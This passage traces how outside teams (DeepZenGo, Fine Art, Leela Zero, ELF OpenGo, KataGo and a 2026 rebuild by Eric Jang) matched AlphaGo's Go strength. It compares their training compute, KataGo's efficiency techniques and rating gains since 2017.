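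Neural networks also owed their success to faster computers. In 2008, Sutskever helped train a network with a single hidden layer to predict expert moves. It predicted 34.6% of them, too few to play at a reasonable level. Issawiki describes a proposed experiment that would help separate the effects of better methods and faster computers. Researchers would use modern hardware but only what was known about neural networks in the 1970s or 1980s. The 2014 tests by Maddison and colleagues come fairly close to this for Go. Enlarging the network while keeping the same basic design raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 55.2% and its rating by about 1,200 points.

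## How quickly other programs reached the same strength

In 2018 a Facebook program running on a single graphics chip won all 20 of its games against top professionals. A year later one programmer trained a slightly stronger program with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Such copies are evidence about whether AlphaGo needed its team's large resources. If rivals can match a published result quickly, with small teams and few machines, the method was enough.

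The record contains both patterns. Facebook needed thousands of chips to copy AlphaGo Zero, and the cheap copies came later.

| Program | Built by | Training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZenGo, November 2016 | Zen's programmers and Dwango | – | lost 1–2 to Cho Chikun |
| Fine Art, March 2017 | Tencent | – | beat Ryo Ichiriki in an even game |
| Leela Zero, from late 2017 | volunteers | about ten times KataGo's | similar to ELF OpenGo by 2019 |
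| ELF OpenGo, 2018–2019 | seven Facebook researchers | 74 GPU-years | won 20–0 against four professionals |
| KataGo, June 2019 | David Wu | 1.4 GPU-years | beat ELF OpenGo in 60% of games |

### From AlphaGo's papers to working copies

DeepMind described AlphaGo Fan in January 2016. Zen's programmers, supported by the Japanese internet company Dwango, then added deep networks to Zen to build DeepZenGo. In November, DeepZenGo played three games without a handicap against Cho Chikun, a veteran 9 dan professional, and won one. Twenty months earlier, Cho had given Crazy Stone a three-stone handicap and won.

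By March 2017, Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had a stronger program called Fine Art. That month it won the UEC Cup, a tournament for Go programs in Tokyo, and later beat the Japanese professional Ryo Ichiriki without a handicap. Two rival teams had reached professional level within 14 months of DeepMind's paper. Because both programs are proprietary, they are better evidence of how fast rivals improved than of how much it cost them. The rivals were also still trying to catch up with AlphaGo, which had kept improving. Its Master version had already won its 60 online games.

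AlphaGo Zero's paper of October 2017 described a new method that was simpler to copy in one way, because it needed no human games, but it did need millions of games of self-play. Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Leela Zero got these games from volunteers who donated time on their graphics chips, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. Tencent also released PhoenixGo, a program based on AlphaGo Zero's design, with a trained network that anyone could download. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists PhoenixGo among the open copies.

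Facebook's researchers started their copy, ELF OpenGo, in early 2018. On 2 May, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reported that the program had 14 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 players. It also reported a 200–0 win over Leela Zero. Tian and Zitnick corrected this result a day later, because a fault in their setup had given Leela Zero less time than they intended. The repeated match ended 198–2.

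The program won all 20 games against the professionals, five against each player. According to *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), it took 50 seconds a move on one V100, a graphics chip for data centres, while the professionals had unlimited time. Facebook paid them to play and offered a substantial bonus for winning.

ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against four professionals set a rough lower limit on its strength. A player with an 86% chance of winning each game, equivalent to a lead of about 320 Elo points, has only a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row. If the professionals were about as strong as Lee Sedol, who was at roughly 3,500 on DeepMind's scale, ELF OpenGo was probably above 3,800. That would put it slightly ahead of AlphaGo Lee, which had played on 48 of Google's TPU chips. Tian and colleagues expected ELF OpenGo to run about as well on a consumer graphics card as it did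 on the V100.

Facebook's researchers gave no training details for the version that played the professionals, because they had changed the code while training it and could not reproduce it. They then trained a new version from scratch on 2,000 GPUs. It reached superhuman strength in 9 days, and the final network, taken from later in the 16-day run, was about 150 points stronger than the earlier version. DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero. GPUs and TPUs are hard to compare, but both companies had far more machines than a university group.

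ELF OpenGo suggests that a large team was not essential once DeepMind had published its method. Seven people wrote the paper, and within about four months of starting they had a program that beat top professionals. Their result doesn't suggest that a large amount of training compute was unnecessary.

### How KataGo cut the cost of training

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street trained KataGo on no more than 28 V100 GPUs for 19 days, or about 1.4 GPU-years. Facebook's final network had taken about 74 GPU-years. If a V100 cost $2 an hour to rent, KataGo's training would have cost roughly $25,000 and Facebook's $1.3 million.

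In 400 games with equal numbers of simulations, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo 239 times, a lead of about 70 Elo points. It did slightly better when both programs had equal time on the same chip. Both programs started from random moves and learned only from games they played against themselves. Both teams trained on V100 GPUs, so faster chips can't explain why KataGo needed less GPU time.

To find out what did, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed each time. He then estimated how much longer training takes to reach the same strength without that technique.

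| Technique | How it works | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | searches fully on some moves and briefly on the rest | × 1.37 |
| Forced exploration | tries unlikely moves, then leaves the failures out of the training targets | × 1.25 |
| Global pooling | gives every part of the network a summary of the whole board | × 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | trains the network to predict the opponent's next move too | × 1.30 |
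| Ownership and score | trains the network to predict who will hold each point, and the final margin | × 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs | tells the network about features such as stones in danger of capture | × 1.55 |

The first technique deals with a conflict between the network's two tasks, judging positions and choosing moves. Each game gives only one result to learn from when judging positions, so many quick games are best for that task. Learning to choose moves needs long searches, because a short search mostly repeats the network's first guess. At the start of training, KataGo ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the others, and it used only the long searches to learn to choose moves. This averages 225 simulations a move, so KataGo could play more than two and a half games with the computation needed for one game with 600 simulations on every move.

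The ownership targets help by recording who ended up with each point. When a program loses because it misjudged one corner, this record shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not.

The six factors multiply to a saving of about 9 times, well short of 50. Wu thinks this figure is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when he stopped the two-day runs, and he attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. KataGo probably also saved a good deal of computation by starting with a small network and enlarging it in stages, whereas Facebook trained a full-sized network throughout. By Wu's measure, KataGo's first network needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per position as its last.

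Some of these ideas were older than AlphaGo Zero. Facebook's darkforest learned to predict the opponent's reply in 2015, and Wu revived the idea. So DeepMind could have made at least part of the saving in 2017 if its researchers had known which old ideas were worth keeping.

KataGo was also more useful to players for handicap games. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes it as good at these games, which ELF OpenGo and similar programs play badly. Those programs are trained only to win, while KataGo also tries to improve its score, so it still has a useful goal when it starts far behind.

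### A rebuild for a few thousand dollars

By 2026 one person could build a Go program of this kind with about $10,000 of computing. Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google, did so during a sabbatical. He said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview from May 2026, that the computing was donated. He spent about $4,000 on exploratory experiments and $3,000 on the final training run.

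Jang relied heavily on AI coding tools, mostly two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The tools wrote code, ran whole experiments from a short description and tuned the program's settings. They were worse at deciding which experiment to run next or when to abandon a line of work, and Jang often had to ask the right question before they found a fault in the system.

Jang spent the $3,000 training his program against KataGo, a superhuman opponent that had already taken many GPU-years to train, so his result did not repeat AlphaGo Zero's. At the time of the interview, he was still checking whether his method worked from random play. He found several of Wu's techniques unnecessary with such a strong starting point, but this doesn't show whether a program trained without KataGo would need them.

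The program's strength is also uncertain. *AutoGo*, the page that accompanies Jang's code, reports a 77% win rate for his best network against a 2026 version of KataGo. That does not prove the network is the better player in general, because it trained against KataGo, as did the programs that beat KataGo by luring it into blunders.

### Why cheap copies don't make AlphaGo cheap

Jang argued that doing something first always takes far more computing power than catching up. The first team wants a result soon and has little reason to save computing power until it has one. DeepMind may therefore have used much more than it needed.

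Later teams also had DeepMind's papers, which gave the design of the network, the size of the searches and roughly how many games to play. DeepMind released no code and did not state every setting, so Facebook's researchers had to choose some values themselves, including the constant that controls how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Above all, the later teams knew that the method worked. If a copy plays badly, its programmers can assume that they have made a mistake and look for it. DeepMind's researchers had to consider that the idea itself might be wrong, and some of their computing must have gone into ideas that failed. Jang spent more on exploration than on his final run, even though he was following a known method. The final run is likely to be a smaller share of the total for a team that has no known method to follow.

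Chips had also improved, which matters little when comparing KataGo with ELF OpenGo but a lot when comparing either with AlphaGo Fan. Jang said that half as many new desktop chips could now replace the V100s Wu had used.

So the copies can't show that a small team could have built AlphaGo in 2015, but they are better evidence of what other programmers lacked at the time. In January 2016 darkforest had 64 GPUs and was ranked 5 dan at best. By mid-2019 Wu had trained a superhuman program with fewer than half as many GPUs, and it could play on one. Each V100 did much more work than a 2015 GPU, but Facebook had plenty of machines in both periods. Facebook's Go program improved from amateur to superhuman mainly because its researchers had learned how to use them.

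This supports the earlier estimate that methods explain most of AlphaGo's lead. It doesn't show how much money and staff DeepMind needed to find those methods, and a large budget may have mattered most at that stage.

### Progress after 2017

Go programs kept this gain and continued to improve. Their progress since then looks more like a return to the old rate of improvement than a lasting increase in it, though the evidence is weaker than for the years before 2016.

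Programs from outside DeepMind also reached the new level. At the old trend of 200 to 230 points a year, programs would have needed eight to nine and a half years to get from Crazy Stone to the lower limit for ELF OpenGo, which anyone could download. They took less than three. Other programs did not fall back towards the old trend when DeepMind retired AlphaGo, as they should have if AlphaGo had been only an unusually expensive machine.

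The best evidence on the rate of progress over the next two years is KataGo's training history, which gives ratings for its second and third runs on one scale with an arbitrary zero point.

| Run | GPUs | Training days | Final rating, 20-layer-block network | Final rating, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2019 | up to 28 | 19 | 908 | 908 |
| December 2019 to June 2020 | 28 to 46 | 157 | 1,645 | 1,919 |

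The best network of 2020 was twice as deep as the best of 2019, and the two were rated with the same number of simulations rather than the same amount of time. Comparing networks of equal size is therefore fairer, and it shows a gain of 737 points. Much of this gain came from longer training, since the third run used about 13 times as much training compute as the second. Better technique also helped, since the third run overtook the second in only about two weeks.

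ELF OpenGo extends the record back to April 2018. Its final version was about 150 points stronger than the version that played the professionals, and KataGo's 2019 network was about 70 points stronger than ELF's final version. Adding the later gain of 737 points gives a total of roughly 960 points by June 2020, or 440 a year, which is twice the old rate.

However, most of these points come from games between closely related programs, which can distort ratings. When Tian and colleagues compared each saved network with the one before it, saving networks more often produced a higher total gain. The ratings also kept rising during a stretch of training in which a broader comparison showed the program getting worse. KataGo's developers used a wide mix of opponents to limit such effects, but they still warn that large rating gaps may not be exact. If half of the 960 points were inflation, the yearly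 gain would be 220, the same as before AlphaGo.

Measuring in stones also removes most of the difference. An estimate based on David Silver's handicap figures puts a stone at about 366 points at AlphaGo's level, so a gain of 440 points a year is about 1.2 stones. This is close to the one stone a year that Grace found for the decades before 2013.

Progress within a run was uneven, so gains over a short period were a poor guide to the overall rate. In the third run, the largest network gained only three points between days 117 and 145. It then gained 229 points in 12 days, after the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network.

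The record has no yearly figures on the same scale after June 2020. KataGo's training moved to volunteers' computers that November. A post by lightvector and ez4u in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* (2020) gives a rating of about 13,227 for an early network from this run, but the scale has a different zero point, so subtracting 1,919 would be meaningless. A month into the run, a contributor to the same discussion guessed that the program might gain a full stone in a year.

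KataGo probably improved more slowly after 2020. As of 2024, its developers wrote that the volunteer run had improved "a bit" on the 2020 network. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, PC_Screen found that a newer network design scored 65% against the strongest network of the 2020 design over 100 games at one second a move. That is a gain of about 110 Elo points, or half a year of progress at the old rate. The newer design first appeared in January 2023.

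More computing power was going into these smaller gains. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's latest networks at the time had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, over half of what Facebook had used for ELF OpenGo. Wu had made it possible to reach the 2018 level with little computing power, but going well beyond that level again took a lot.

Go programs have kept improving, though. KataGo's volunteer training run has had 1,520 contributors and produced more than 106 million training games since 2020, according to its website. In July 2026 KataGo's developers released their first networks based on transformers, the design behind most language models, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks. The volunteer run switched to them in August. By September the developers suspected that faults in the training were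 still limiting the new networks, and expected further gains from fixing those faults.
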